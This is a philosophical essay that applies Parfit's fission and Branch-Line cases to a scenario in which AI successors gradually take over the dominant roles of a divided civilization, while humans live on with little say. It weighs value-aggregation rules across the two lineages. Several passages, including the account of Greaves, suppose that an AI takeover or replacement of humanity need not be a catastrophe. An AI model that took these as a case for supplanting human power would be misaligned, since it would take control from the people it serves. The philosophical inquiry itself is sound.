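Cooper (2008), in *Nozick, Parfit, and Platonic Glasses*, describes a continuer's closeness as a combination of weighted dimensions. In the Ship of Theseus, sailors replace a ship's planks one by one, and someone builds a second ship out of the discarded planks. Cooper suggests that the case is so puzzling because physical make-up and functional structure arguably have equal weight for a ship. The human lineage resembles the ship made of old planks, and the AI lineage resembles the one that kept sailing. Humanity continues as the human lineage if descent and territory have more weight, and as the AI lineage if projects and capability do. If the two lineages are equally close, there is no closest continuer.

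Nozick's theory does not supply the weights. In an extract posted as *closest continuer, closest predecessor and the quandary of overlap situations* (2010), he writes that the view structures the issues but does not by itself answer the question. Under his theory, though, if the successors inherited much less from humanity, they might not be close enough to count as continuers, in which case there would have been no division.

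Nozick also thought he would care equally about any closest continuer that was close enough, however close it was. Parfit tests this with a range of cases in which surgeons replace more and more of a person's cells and psychology with those of Greta Garbo. On Nozick's view, concern remains complete up to some point in the range and then falls, although the cases on either side of that point differ by only a few cells and perhaps one new desire.

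Parfit at first calls this pattern irrational. He then withdraws the criticism, because Nozick openly prefers to care about identity as if it were all-or-nothing, and wishful thinking can be practically rational if it makes someone's life more satisfying.

That defence is much weaker for a civilization, where other people bear the consequences. A slight change in the weight given to territory could shift all of our concern from billions of humans to machines, or back again. Parfit recommends describing how, and how far, each candidate continues the original, and then asking how much each of those relations matters. This approach does not require us to choose one lineage as the sole continuation.

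Weighing two candidates can't decide between them if they are exactly alike. In *A Structural Framework for Succession*, Shkrob (2026) proves a general result about such ties, mainly with AI systems that developers copy or retrain in mind. The framework records the states of a system, the modifications that lead from one state to another and, for each feature worth tracking, which later features count as its descendants. A feature can have no descendants, one or several.

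Suppose a civilization has two descendants, and swapping them would leave the recorded structure unchanged. Then under any rule that relies only on that structure, either both are successors or neither is.

Shkrob illustrates this with algebra. The polynomial *x*² + 1 has no factors that use only real numbers, but with complex numbers it does:

*x*² + 1 = (*x* − *i*)(*x* + *i*), where *i*² = −1

Swapping *i* and −*i* throughout leaves all the arithmetic correct, so nothing in the arithmetic makes one factor rather than the other the heir of the original polynomial. Mathematicians just choose which root to call *i*. A rule that ignores names cannot separate things that differ only in name, so picking a single heir requires something from outside the structure, such as a coin toss or a treaty. Lefty and Righty come close to differing only in name, since Parfit stipulates that the two halves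 of the brain are exactly alike.

The human and AI lineages are not symmetric in this way, because only one of them descends biologically from people alive today, and swapping them would change that fact. As Shkrob notes, the result does not constrain any rule where no symmetry exists, so it does not apply here. A rule could favour humans because of their ancestry, or AI systems because of what they can do, and neither choice would be arbitrary in the way that favouring Lefty would be. Either choice could still be wrong, and the mathematics does not support one rule over the other.

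Much also depends on what the description includes. The two lineages might look interchangeable if it mentioned only who inherits literature and science, but that would be because it left out bodies. The result could apply again within the AI lineage, for example if two identical copies of one system both claimed to be its continuation.

Shkrob's framework also assumes that whether a feature has a descendant does not depend on which other features are present, although describing the states in more detail can sometimes avoid this restriction. The assumption resembles Parfit's intrinsicness premise, and both fit literature better than votes or purchasing power.

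### Who counts as humanity

How much weight people give to bodies or to minds depends partly on what they think they themselves are. Sauchelli's *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* asks who "we" are when people warn that AI could destroy us. One of the two kinds of answer it considers is animalism, which holds that each of us is a human organism. Animalists might count later species descended from *Homo sapiens* as part of "us", but on their view a non-biological AI system could never be one of us, however much it had learned from us.

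On the psychological approach, each of us is a mind or self, so whether an AI system could be one of us depends on what minds require. If consciousness needs living tissue, ordinary computers are ruled out. If it needs only the right functional organization, some AI systems could be among us, though with unusual abilities. If only those systems survived, we would not necessarily have gone extinct. Sauchelli doubts that current systems qualify, because it is unclear whether the relevant kind of consciousness is possible in digital form.

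The psychological approach supports the comparison with division less than one might expect, because being one of us is different from continuing one of us. A baby born today will be one of us on either theory, but nobody already alive will survive as that baby. Sauchelli treats "we" as the sum of individual people, and a new AI mind would add to that sum. To continue a particular person's life, it would need that person's memories and intentions, which a digital copy of their brain might have. The successors in the scenario instead learn from the human record as a whole.

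In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. She argues that humans could survive while humanity ended, for instance if a virus destroyed everyone's ability to reason, or if everyone lived wretchedly under a world tyranny. She also discusses an example from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which each generation starts from scratch, unaware that earlier ones existed. The species survives, but Frick thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" has gone. So having human bodies and human ancestors does not guarantee that the human lineage continues humanity either.

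Finneron-Burns includes bodies because people feel kinship with their own kind, which may matter to us even if it would not matter from the point of view of the universe. Sauchelli objects that this kinship should guide important choices only if there is a good enough reason for it to matter. That standard may be too strict, since most parents could not give a stranger a good reason for caring more about their own children, and few people think they should stop. But loyalty to one's own kind has a worse history than loyalty to one's children, so there are limits to what it can justify.

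Under Finneron-Burns's definition, a civilization could divide into two lineages, neither of which is humanity, although together they have everything the definition requires. The AI lineage would lack human bodies. The humans could lose the other requirements if they left reasoning, science and art to the machines, and she mentions a dependence on technology so complete that people lose their intelligence. Parfit asked how a double success could be a failure. It could be one here because each success would be only partial. The humans need not end up this way, since people with leisure and medicine can go on thinking and writing even if nobody in power pays attention.

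Other definitions are much wider. The philosopher Toby Ord, as quoted by Finneron-Burns, says that his definition of "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) argues that AI replacing *Homo sapiens* as the dominant species need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the AI had the intelligence and sentience that make humans special. She adds that even a takeover by AI without sentience need not be a catastrophe if that AI went on to create large numbers of beings with very good lives.

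Greaves also considers a definition in terms of "Earth-originating" life, for reasons other than loyalty to the planet. In her view, unrelated aliens do not make up for the extinction of life on Earth, because the amount of value destroyed is what counts, not its share of the universe's total.

Ord and Greaves want to identify events that would destroy most of the value of the future. Case C, in which humans lose their power and successors flourish, may well not be one of them. But Greaves can accept this without holding that the successors continue anyone alive today, so her argument bears on the outcome reading but does not support the prudential one. Ord's definition also suits his purpose, but it could mislead, because once AI systems count as humanity, "humanity is flourishing" could be true in case C even though humans have lost nearly all their say.

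### Children instead of branches

Moravec called intelligent machines the children of our minds, and parenthood may describe the case better than division does. Parents bring a new being into the world, teach it what they know and live beside it for years. They may be proud of what it achieves, but they do not think they survive as their child. Pride in a successor's achievements would fit either description, since Parfit expects each person who results from a division to take pride in the other's achievements, as we do in our children's.

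Commitments are a better test. Lefty and Righty would inherit the patient's intentions, and perhaps his guilt. Parfit quotes Wiggins's remark that a criminal "could scarcely evade responsibility by contriving his own fission". Most people think children are neither bound by their parents' commitments nor responsible for everything their parents did. AI systems that ran a national treasury would presumably have to honour its bonds, much as the Czech and Slovak republics took over Czechoslovakia's obligations. But it would be strange to hold those systems responsible for the slave trade. By this test, institutions can continue in the AI lineage, but the AI systems are more like children.

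A civilization passes on its past by teaching, so memory favours parenthood less strongly than it first seems to. Lefty would seem to remember the patient's wedding from the inside, whereas an AI system knows about the First World War from letters, histories and photographs, as does anyone born in 2000. Having a child is very different from surviving oneself, but a civilization survives by bringing up the next generation, because it outlasts its members only if they have children or take in newcomers.

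Parenthood and division can therefore both accurately describe a civilization. Only one of them can describe an individual person, and parenthood fits better. The AI successors are at most something like her children or pupils, so she can care about them a great deal, but not in the way she cares about her own future.

The word "children" also leaves open how close the relationship is. Parfit notes that, in one sense, all of a person's relatives are equally relatives, even birds, which are very distant cousins. It doesn't follow that birds should get an equal share of an inheritance. Similarly, if AI successors kept little of what humans know and value, calling them our children would tell us little about how close they are to us.

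### One patient or eight billion people

The patient in My Division has one point of view and one set of interests. He can compare Lefty's prospects with Righty's much as he might compare two periods of his own future. Parfit denies that Lefty and Righty together make up a third person, partly because such a person would have no mental life of its own. A civilization has no mental life of its own either. When people say that a civilization hopes to survive, they can only mean that some of its members hope it will.

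Most of those members will not be in either lineage for long. The transition takes decades and its results may last for centuries, so nearly everyone alive at the start will die before the lineages have moved far apart. They would have died by then even without AI. Finneron-Burns makes a similar point about Ord's phrases "our future" and "our potential". She was forty when she wrote and could expect to live about forty-three more years. She did not foresee making any great discoveries in that time, yet Ord's "our" includes her.

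She compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the old ones. A forest can last ten thousand years without any of its trees living longer than usual. She adds that the good of humanity can conflict with the good of individual humans, for example if people have to accept much poorer lives now so that humanity can last longer.

The prudential reading therefore cannot rest on My Division alone. Nobody alive before a civilization divides is related to either lineage as the patient is to Lefty. People do have attachments to things like their grandchildren, language, profession, faith or country, which give them reasons to care about what comes after them. Flourishing AI successors might satisfy some of those reasons, but the reasons come from what each person happens to care about, not from a theory of what matters in survival.

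These connections are also very unevenly spread. Suppose the AI lineage inherits nine-tenths of what is in the world's libraries, and so has a strong connection with humanity as a whole. A number theorist may live to see AI systems solve the problems she spent her career on, and feel that her work is in good hands. A man whose life has centred on his village council, and on a language that hardly anyone writes down, may find nothing in the AI lineage that he recognizes as his. The patient's case is different because his whole mental life continues in both Lefty and Righty. He has both the hopes for Lefty and the fears for Righty, whereas the number theorist's satisfaction and the villager's loss belong to different people.

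## An original that lives on beside its successor

In the scenario, humans stay behind, remembering how things used to be, while something made from the human record moves ahead of them. My Division has no one left behind, because the patient's old body dies. Parfit described another case much closer to the scenario, and he found his own view of it hard to believe.

### The Branch-Line Case

Parfit begins his discussion of personal identity with a story about a machine called the Teletransporter. A traveller on Earth presses a button, and a scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell. The scanner sends the recording by radio to Mars, where another machine builds a Replica of him out of new matter. The Replica believes that he is the traveller and has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. The traveller makes this trip many times.

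One day the traveller presses the button and nothing seems to happen. An attendant explains that the New Scanner records people without destroying them, and that in an hour he can talk to himself on Mars. He then learns that the New Scanner seems to damage the hearts of the people it scans. He will be healthy on Mars, but on Earth he should expect his heart to fail within a few days. Parfit calls this the Branch-Line Case, because the traveller is now on a branch line that will soon end, while his Replica is on the main line with forty years ahead.

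The Replica tries to console the traveller. He says that he loves the traveller's wife, and that he and she will look after the children together. He also has the drafts of the traveller's unfinished book and fully intends to finish it. The traveller recently said much the same to a dying friend, and now learns that it helps only a little. Still, he decides that dying while a Replica lives on is not quite as bad as simply dying.

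This case is more like coexistence than My Division is. One man is plainly the original, still in his old body, and the other began as a copy. The copy received everything he has as information, much as AI systems learn about people from what people have written. The two men have very unequal prospects. The question arises after the division, when the man with the worse prospects wants to know what the other man's life is worth to him.

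Copying may also be a weaker relation than division. Otsuka (2017) argues that a person can rationally anticipate the experiences of someone who results from his fission, but not those of his Replica. On this account, a person who undergoes fission becomes somebody else through a "substantial change". The traveller does not seem to have become anybody else, since he is still standing in the cubicle. Parfit would reply that an unusual cause does not matter if the effect is the same. But if Otsuka is right, an argument about transplanted halves of a brain doesn't automatically apply to copies, and an AI lineage that learned from the human record is at best a copy.

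### The Sleeping Pill and the Physics Exam

Parfit argues that the traveller's relation to his Replica contains almost everything that matters. Two things make this hard to believe. The Replica is continuous with the traveller as he was when he pressed the button, so nothing the traveller has thought since then will reach Mars unless he says it over the intercom. The two lives also overlap, which makes it obvious that the Replica is another person, since he feels nothing when the traveller pinches himself.

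Parfit answers the first worry with the example of a real sleeping pill. Someone who takes it stays awake for about an hour but later remembers nothing of the second half-hour. Suppose that during that second half-hour he solves a practical problem that has been bothering him. He will forget any decision he makes, so he has to write himself a letter, as if to someone else, and leave it where he is bound to find it. Parfit had taken such pills, and once found a letter of this kind under his razor. He had been on a branch line for half an hour, and it had done him no harm.

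To explain the overlap, Parfit imagines a physics exam. A candidate has fifteen minutes left and can think of two ways to tackle the last question. He has a device that blocks communication between the hemispheres of his brain when he raises an eyebrow. He divides his mind for ten minutes, does one calculation with each hand, then reunites it to write out the better result. In each stream of thought he can see his other hand moving, but he knows no more about his thoughts in the other stream than about those of his neighbour at the next desk. It would be strange to say that the exam involved two extra people who lived for ten minutes. The traveller can likewise think of himself as having one stream of consciousness on Earth and another on Mars. Parfit says this could not be a factual mistake, since it only redescribes facts the traveller already knows.

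The traveller's position is frightening because his brain will soon die, and neither analogy includes this. The candidate's two streams rejoin, and afterwards he remembers both calculations. The man who took the pill wakes up with the same brain. Parfit has other arguments that keeping the same brain doesn't matter much, but a reader who rejects them can accept everything he says about the pill and the exam and still think that the traveller is about to die in the ordinary way.

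Before pressing the button, the traveller could look forward to the forty years on Mars. Afterwards, Parfit advises, he has to direct his concern back past the point of division and then forward down the main line. Parfit concedes that this would be difficult and that this is one of the cases where his view is hardest to believe. He doesn't think the difficulty refutes the view, because it is what one would expect.

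Three years later, in *A Response*, Parfit (1987) admitted that he would find it far easier to believe that what matters is that soon nobody alive will be him. He also distinguished direct from derivative concern about one's own future. Direct concern includes the fear of pain and death. Derivative concern comes from caring about something else, as when a woman wants to stay active to finish her work or protect the people she loves. Nearly everything the Replica says to the traveller addresses derivative concern. People who are told that AI systems will finish their theorems and look after their grandchildren get the same kind of reassurance.

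### Forty years of overlap

After cases in which the overlap lasts minutes or days, Parfit imagines a dying man whose Replica was created forty years ago and has lived his own life ever since. He grants that having this Replica is better for the man than dying without one, but thinks it "not nearly as good as ordinary survival". If the Replica had been created ten minutes ago, he thinks it would be about as good as ordinary survival. Nozick, who proposed the closest-continuer theory, also thought that such brief overlaps matter little. Parfit names no point between ten minutes and forty years at which the loss becomes serious, and on his view there is probably no sharp one.

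His advice to the traveller helps to explain the concession. The dying man has to trace his concern for the Replica back through forty years of his own life and then forward through forty years of the Replica's, which adds up to eighty years of change. At thirty, both men loved the same woman and were writing the same book. By seventy, the man on Earth may have remarried and given up writing to keep bees, while the Replica has become a grandfather on Mars. The Replica can't continue this man's life from where it ends, because their lives diverged forty years ago.

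This limit is serious for a divided civilization, whose two lineages might exist side by side for centuries. Parfit's confident verdict covers at most the very beginning of that time. It may be unclear when the beginning was, because the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe is gradual. Dating the process requires choosing a starting point, such as when AI systems stop getting most of their new ideas from living people.

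### Three groups of people

Strictly, relation R holds between the mental states of persons, and no individual's mental life continues in the AI lineage the way the patient's continues in Lefty. But a generation can pass on its beliefs, intentions and unfinished work. If this counts as a collective counterpart of relation R, we then need to ask which generations have it.

Parfit imagines people who reproduce by dividing, as amoebae do. Eve divides into Secunda and Tertia, who each divide in turn, and so on. Quarta descends from Secunda and Septima from Tertia. Eve is psychologically continuous with both Quarta and Septima, but they are not continuous with each other, because a chain of continuity can run forwards or backwards in time but not back to Eve and then forward again. The philosopher Anthony Brueckner objected that if continuity is transitive, the two branches of a division must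 be continuous with each other. Parfit (1993) replied that it is transitive only in one direction in time.

People alive before the division are in the same position as Eve, or as the traveller before he presses the button. They have reason for both hope and fear about each lineage, because both lineages will carry forward their knowledge and aims.

People who live through the division start out in that position and end up like the traveller after he leaves the cubicle. The AI lineage carries forward what they thought and wanted before the division, but nothing they have thought since, except what they manage to pass on. Suppose a doctor was forty at the division and is now eighty. AI systems inherited the medicine she practised at forty, but not what she has since learned about growing old in a world that no longer needs doctors. She can still care about the AI lineage through its connection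 to her younger self, but that connection becomes more distant the longer she lives.

Humans born afterwards are in Quarta's position, and the AI systems around them are in Septima's. A woman born sixty years after the division was not alive before it, so she cannot direct her concern back to that time. To trace a connection to the AI lineage, she has to go back past her own birth and through her parents' and grandparents' lives. She is related to her second cousins by the same sort of route. Shared ancestry doesn't make an AI system's success a continuation of anything in her life, though it may explain why they both know Tolstoy, and she may enjoy talking to it about him.

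*Fission, sameness, and survival* disputes the rule that gives this result. It argues that relation R does hold across branches, which it calls "interbranch survival", and that this creates a problem for Parfit's account of survival. If so, the woman might be R-related to AI systems after all, since she and they share thousands of beliefs from the same ancestors. But two pupils who learned from the same textbook also share many beliefs, and neither has a special reason to dread the other's visit to the dentist. If relation R holds that easily, it isn't enough to justify special concern. The objection may therefore work against Parfit's definitions, but it doesn't connect the woman to the AI lineage in any way that would console her.

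### After 1, 40 and 200 years

The effect of time is easier to see with numbers, even invented ones. Suppose that each lineage loses half of its distinctive inheritance every forty years. The word "distinctive" is Parfit's, and excludes things that everyone passes on, such as knowing how to speak or swim. The fiftieth person in Eve's tree still inherits those from her, though perhaps nothing that set Eve apart from other people. Suppose too that what one lineage loses has no bearing on what the other loses. After *t* years:

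share kept by each lineage = (1/2)^(*t*/40)

share that both lineages keep = (1/2)^(*t*/40) × (1/2)^(*t*/40) = (1/2)^(*t*/20)

| Years since the division | Kept by each lineage | Kept by both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 97% |
| 40 | 50% | 25% |
| 200 | 3% | 0.1% |

The true rate might be much slower, especially if the lineages keep talking to each other. They might also tend to keep the same things, and so have more in common than the last column suggests. But if their losses are independent, the lineages drift apart twice as fast as either drifts from its ancestors.

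One year after the division, nearly every living human remembers the time before it. A composer could hand an unfinished symphony to an AI system with hardly any explanation, because the system would know the music she grew up with and what she was trying to do. Parfit's defence of brief overlaps is most plausible at this stage, although a year is much longer than the ten minutes he mentions.

Forty years after the division, everyone under forty belongs to the group born after it. Older people are in roughly the position of Parfit's dying man, with a successor that separated from them half a lifetime ago. They may be right to think the AI lineage still carries on something of theirs, but by Parfit's own standard that is a poor substitute for carrying on themselves.

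Drifting apart is not always bad. In Parfit's view, the value of a person's relation to someone later depends partly on how strongly they are connected and partly on what the later person is like. He would not mind if hypnosis removed his laziness and his fear of flying, although the resulting person would be less connected to him. People alive before the division might likewise think better of a greatly changed AI lineage if it had lost the human taste for revenge. But that would not give people born after the division a connection to the AI lineage that they never had.

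Two hundred years after the division, every living human will have been born after it, unless medicine has greatly lengthened human lives. The human lineage may have kept little of what people cared about before the division. The AI lineage could have kept more, since a system built at the time of the division might still be running, with exact records of its conversations with people long dead. Someone alive before the division might therefore recognize more of her own concerns in the AI lineage than in her human descendants. But a man born 170 years after the division has a stake in the human lineage because he lives in it, whether or not he has any connection with her.

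If the connection were weaker at the start, all of this would happen sooner. At the invented rate, an AI lineage that began with half of the human inheritance would start where a fully connected one would be after forty years, so even people who had just lived through the division would have a successor about as distant as the forty-year Replica. Very little would change for people born afterwards.

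### A consolation for someone who is dying

The traveller has only a few days to live, and his Replica promises to take up his life where he leaves off. The human lineage, however, may go on indefinitely beside its successor. Sienicki and Sienicki represent effective human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, where a low value describes limited influence at a particular time. A single value doesn't measure how many people live with that limited influence, or for how long. If agency stays near zero for two centuries, seven or eight generations spend their lives in that condition.

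Suppose that the New Scanner did not damage the traveller's heart. He goes home in good health and finds that his Replica has returned from Mars, moved in with his wife, and begun bringing up his children. The Replica has also finished the traveller's book, sold it to a publisher, and arranged a pleasant flat and a generous allowance for him. The Replica has done everything he promised in the original case, where the traveller was dying. But because the traveller is going to live, he has good reason to object to nearly all of it.

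The traveller's relation to his Replica is the same in both versions of the story, because the same memories and intentions reached Mars at the same moment and from the same cause. Only his prospects on Earth have changed, so the Replica's promises must have been consoling partly because the traveller was not going to be able to do what the Replica promised. Once he can, he no longer needs someone else to do it for him. He may still be glad that his children have a second devoted father. But if he complains that he has lost his place in their lives, telling him how well the Replica fills it would not answer his complaint.

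Humans in the scenario are more like this healthy traveller. When an AI system writes a country's laws, the legislators it replaces, or the people who would have become legislators, are still alive and might have liked to do the job themselves. Humans are better off than the traveller in one respect, because AI novelists do not prevent them from writing novels. But power over the laws, like the patient's house, cannot belong wholly to both original and successor.

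The human lineage might be dying after all. Kulveit and colleagues warn that disempowerment could lead to human extinction, or something similar, because human flourishing takes substantial resources that people without influence might be unable to secure. The original Branch-Line Case would then be the better comparison, and it would make sense to console people with the thought that someone will carry on, though they would also be losing far more.

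### Does a lingering original make division worse?

Shunsuke Sasaki argues that it does in *Fission and the Fear of Death* (2026), a poster abstract for the ESPP (2026) conference in Utrecht. Sasaki accepts Parfit's claim that survival doesn't require identity but thinks his account of causation is too vague. Sasaki replaces it with one from the philosopher James Woodward, which belongs to a family of theories that explain causes by what can be manipulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the basic idea: if one thing causes another, changing the first in the right way should change the second.

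Sasaki applies this to survival. A person survives if at least one later being's states depend on hers about as reliably as they would in normal biological survival. Altering one of the traveller's memories before the scan would have changed what the Replica on Mars remembers, but altering it after the scan would not. So the traveller who presses the button survives as the Replica, but the traveller who walks out of the cubicle does not, and he is right to fear death.

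This test also shows a weakness in Parfit's comparison with the sleeping pill. If a surgeon removed a childhood memory during the forgotten half-hour, the man would still lack it the next morning, because the pill erases only his memories of that half-hour. The same surgery on the traveller would have no effect on the Replica. The traveller is therefore far more cut off from his successor than the man who took the pill is from his later self.

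Sasaki's abstract is about persons. Applied to a divided civilization, its criterion would count the AI lineage as continuing living humans only as long as changes in what they thought and wanted still reliably affected it. In the scenario, such changes have almost no effect, with the awkward result that humans who lost their influence would also lose most of the connection that was supposed to console them for losing it. People who died before the division would fare better by this criterion, since what they wrote and did helped shape the successors.

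Sasaki distinguishes three fears: social fear about how one's absence will affect others, physical fear about the process of dying, and existential fear about the permanent end of one's subjective self. A Replica can relieve only the social fear. If the traveller lives long enough after the scan to understand that he will soon die, he will also feel existential fear, and Sasaki counts this as a harm to the man who pressed the button. That man therefore has a strong reason to prefer "clean" branching, in which the machine destroys him as it creates the Replica, to "messy" branching, in which he survives for a while after the scan.

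The first part of this argument is persuasive. Before he presses the button, the traveller has strong reason to care about what happens to the man in the cubicle, just as the patient in My Division has reason to dread Righty's pain. By the same reasoning, people alive before a civilization divides have reason to care how the humans who remain will feel about their position.

Clean branching is preferable only if the traveller's last days would be worse than having no such days at all. They might be, but many people who know they are dying still want the time they have left, to say goodbye or just to sit in the garden. The argument for clean branching counts only the dread. If the New Scanner left his heart alone, he would have no early death to dread, and clean branching would take decades of life from him. Gustafsson and Kosonen (2022), in *Do Lefty and Righty Matter More Than Lefty Alone?*,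 argue that a patient is better off if both halves of his brain find a recipient than if only one does, as long as both recipients have good lives. An original who lives on can likewise make a division better or worse, depending on how his life goes.

For a civilization, clean branching would mean that humans disappeared as soon as their successors arrived. That would leave nobody to mourn the loss of human influence, but it would also take away people's homes, gardens and grandchildren. Sasaki does not propose this, and the argument concerns branches that are about to end, whereas the humans in this scenario have long and comfortable lives ahead of them. If they dread living without a say in anything important, that is a reason to give them more of a say.

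## How the fortunes of two branches combine

Anyone alive before a division has a stake in both branches. If she expects the AI branch to flourish, does she have less reason to care what happens to the human one? A flourishing AI branch may well make her better off, but that could be true even if she has as much reason as ever to want the humans to do well. A better test is how much an improvement in the human branch would be worth to her. If the prudential reading is right, the same improvement is worth less to her when the AI branch does well.

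Philosophers have mainly studied how the fortunes of two branches combine when a person divides. That person's stakes in the later people come from relation R, Derek Parfit's term for psychological connectedness and continuity. A person's stakes in the human and AI lineages come from looser attachments, so the results carry over only if she cares about both lineages.

### Two survivors or one

Parfit thought dividing might be slightly better or slightly worse than ordinary survival. Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that it is better if both recipients have good lives and everything else is equal. The second condition excludes side effects, such as the rivalry in love that Parfit mentioned.

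They compare five outcomes of the double transplant in My Division, and assume that every year of life is equally good in either body.

| Outcome | Lefty | Righty |
|---|---|---|
| Double Failure | Transplant fails | Transplant fails |
| Half Success | Transplant fails | Lives 20 years |
| Single Success | Lives 40 years | Transplant fails |
| One-and-a-Half Success | Lives 40 years | Lives 20 years |
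| Double Success | Lives 40 years | Lives 40 years |

Single Success is better for the patient than Double Failure, since forty more years of good life are better than death. Half Success is also better for him than Double Failure, although he gets only twenty years. So it is good for him to stand in relation R to Lefty and also to Righty, even if Righty's life is short.

One-and-a-Half Success contains both of these good things. If the intrinsicness premise is true, Righty's arrival does not weaken the patient's relation to Lefty. One-and-a-Half Success should therefore be at least as good for him as Single Success.

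In Double Success, Righty lives for twenty more good years than in One-and-a-Half Success, and nothing else changes. That makes Double Success better for Righty, and also for the patient, who has a stake in Righty's life. Since One-and-a-Half Success is at least as good as Single Success, Double Success is better than Single Success too.

The detour through Righty's shorter life lets the argument start from a weaker claim. Adding a survivor only has to leave the patient no worse off, and the definite improvement comes afterwards, when Righty gets his extra years. Gustafsson and Kosonen turn the two steps into general principles:

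- **Prudential Mere-Addition Principle:** gaining relation R to an extra person with a good life does not make an outcome worse for you, provided that nobody else to whom you stand in that relation is worse off.
- **Strong Prudential Pareto Principle:** if you stand in relation R to the same people in two outcomes, and one outcome is better for at least one of them and worse for none, then that outcome is better for you.

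They argue against the Prudential Average View, which holds that a division is worth as much to the patient as a lottery with an even chance of becoming Lefty or Righty. Paul Tappenden made a similar argument in 2011. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, he held that someone about to divide should bet exactly as they would in a game of chance whose possible outcomes match the branches.

Unlike a lottery between two lives, a division makes both lives happen. The lottery is a tempting model because the patient can picture waking up as Lefty or as Righty, but not as both. Averaging the two lives, as one would for a lottery, makes One-and-a-Half Success worth thirty years to the patient, ten fewer than Single Success. He would then have to hope that someone drops the right half of his brain on the way to the operating room, even though the only effect would be to deprive Righty of twenty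 good years.

### What restoring human power would be worth

Suppose we can score how well each branch goes, with zero as neutral and higher scores as better. Restoring human power would raise the human branch from 30 to 60. Either there is no AI branch, or there is one that stays at 100 whatever happens to the humans. The table shows how valuable the restoration would be to someone alive before the division, under five rules for combining branches.

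| Rule | Gain with no AI branch | Gain with an AI branch at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 30 (from 30 to 60) | 30 (from 130 to 160) |
| Average | 30 (from 30 to 60) | 15 (from 65 to 80) |
| Maximum | 30 (from 30 to 60) | 0 (100 before and after) |
| Square root of the sum | 2.27 (from 5.48 to 7.75) | 1.25 (from 11.40 to 12.65) |
| Sum of the square roots | 2.27 (from 5.48 to 7.75) | 2.27 (from 15.48 to 17.75) |

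The rules with square roots use a different scale from the others, so the figures can be compared only within a row. The AI branch doesn't affect the value of the restoration under the sum or the sum of the square roots, but it does under the other three rules.

Someone who has only Lewis's weak wish, that at least one of us survive, would roughly follow the maximum rule. Once the AI branch is at 100, she has no reason to care whether the humans are at 30 or at 60. The Pareto principle excludes this rule, because restoring the humans from 30 to 60 helps one branch and harms neither, so it must be better for her.

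Averaging the fortunes of the two branches violates the mere-addition principle, which holds that adding lives worth living does not make an outcome worse. Adding a human branch at 30 to an AI branch at 100 lowers the average to 65. Even if restoring human power raised the human branch to 60, the average would be only 80. By this rule, anyone who expected AI successors to do better than humans would be better off if the human lineage did not exist, even if human lives were pleasant.

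Averaging also supports the prudential reading less than the table suggests. If the AI branch were at zero, the restoration would still be worth only 15, because the average would rise from 15 to 30. Adding a second branch halves the value of the human gain however well that branch does. Someone who takes comfort in the success of AI successors needs a rule under which that success affects how much the human gain is worth.

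If the total value is the square root of the sum, the restoration is worth less when the AI branch does better, falling from 2.04 with the AI branch at 10 to 1.25 with it at 100. This rule also satisfies both principles, because adding a good branch or improving an existing one always raises the sum and therefore its square root.

The square root of the sum ranks every pair of branches in the same order as the sum. The two rules differ only in the size of the gaps between pairs, which matters when an improvement requires a sacrifice. Suppose the restoration would require her to give up something in her present life worth 2 on the square-root scale. Under the square root of the sum, she should make the sacrifice if there is no AI branch and refuse if there is one at 100. Under the sum of the square roots, she should make it in both cases.

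Gustafsson and Kosonen's principles rule out indifference to the human branch. They leave open whether a flourishing AI branch makes the human one count for less, because they cover only which of two outcomes is better for someone, and the prudential reading is about how much better.

### The value of a part and the value of a whole

Gustafsson and Kosonen hold that the value to you of standing in relation R to a future person depends only on that relation, your life and that person's life, not on who else you are related to in this way. This may seem to imply that the human branch is worth the same with or without a flourishing AI branch.

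Gustafsson and Kosonen's claim about the value of each part doesn't settle how much an improvement is worth, because that depends on the value of the whole. G. E. Moore pointed out in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that a whole need not be worth the sum of its parts. A museum might own two equally fine casts of the same statue. Each is as fine as it would be without the other, but the second probably added less to the collection than the first. Gustafsson and Kosonen can therefore keep their claim and still reject the Prudential Total View, which adds up the well-being of the resulting people.

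This flexibility also gives the defender of averaging a possible reply. Two good songs played at once are worse than either alone. Likewise, the patient's relation to Righty might be good in itself but make things worse for him when added to his relation to Lefty. To exclude this, the mere-addition principle must also assume that good relations of this kind do not spoil each other. That is plausible if Lefty and Righty live on different continents and never hear of each other, because it is hard to see how one relation could then spoil the other.

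A stronger assumption would answer the question that the principles leave open. Write V(*h*, *a*) for the value to her of a human branch at level *h* and an AI branch at level *a*. Suppose that the value of a change in one branch never depends on the level of a branch that stays the same. Then for any human levels *h*₁ and *h*₂, the difference

V(*h*₂, *a*) − V(*h*₁, *a*)

is the same whatever *a* is. It follows that V is the sum of one quantity that depends only on *h* and another that depends only on *a*:

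V(*h*, *a*) = *f*(*h*) + *g*(*a*)

The sum and the sum of the square roots both have this form. The square root of the sum does not.

Anyone who accepts the prudential reading will deny this assumption, so it needs independent support. Pain provides some, because the patient's reason to dread Righty's agony does not shrink when Lefty is comfortable. The assumption is less plausible for a wish that either branch could satisfy, such as the wish that somebody will finish a dictionary. The right rule may therefore depend on what she cares about in each branch.

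### Many modest branches

If relations to several people are all good for you, then perhaps having enough successors with lives barely worth living would be better for you than having one with an excellent life, however good that life is. Gustafsson and Kosonen discuss this as the Prudential Repugnant Conclusion, named after Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a world full of wonderful lives.

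All three rules that satisfy the two principles have this result. Under the sum, and under the square root of the sum, 101 branches at 1 are better than a single branch at 100. Under the sum of the square roots, eleven are enough, because the branch at 100 counts for 10 and each branch at 1 counts for 1.

Gustafsson and Kosonen reply that their argument does not force anyone to accept the conclusion. A perfectionist could hold that some very good lives are better than any number of mediocre ones and still agree that the value of each relation doesn't depend on the others. They add that the conclusion might be true despite being counterintuitive.

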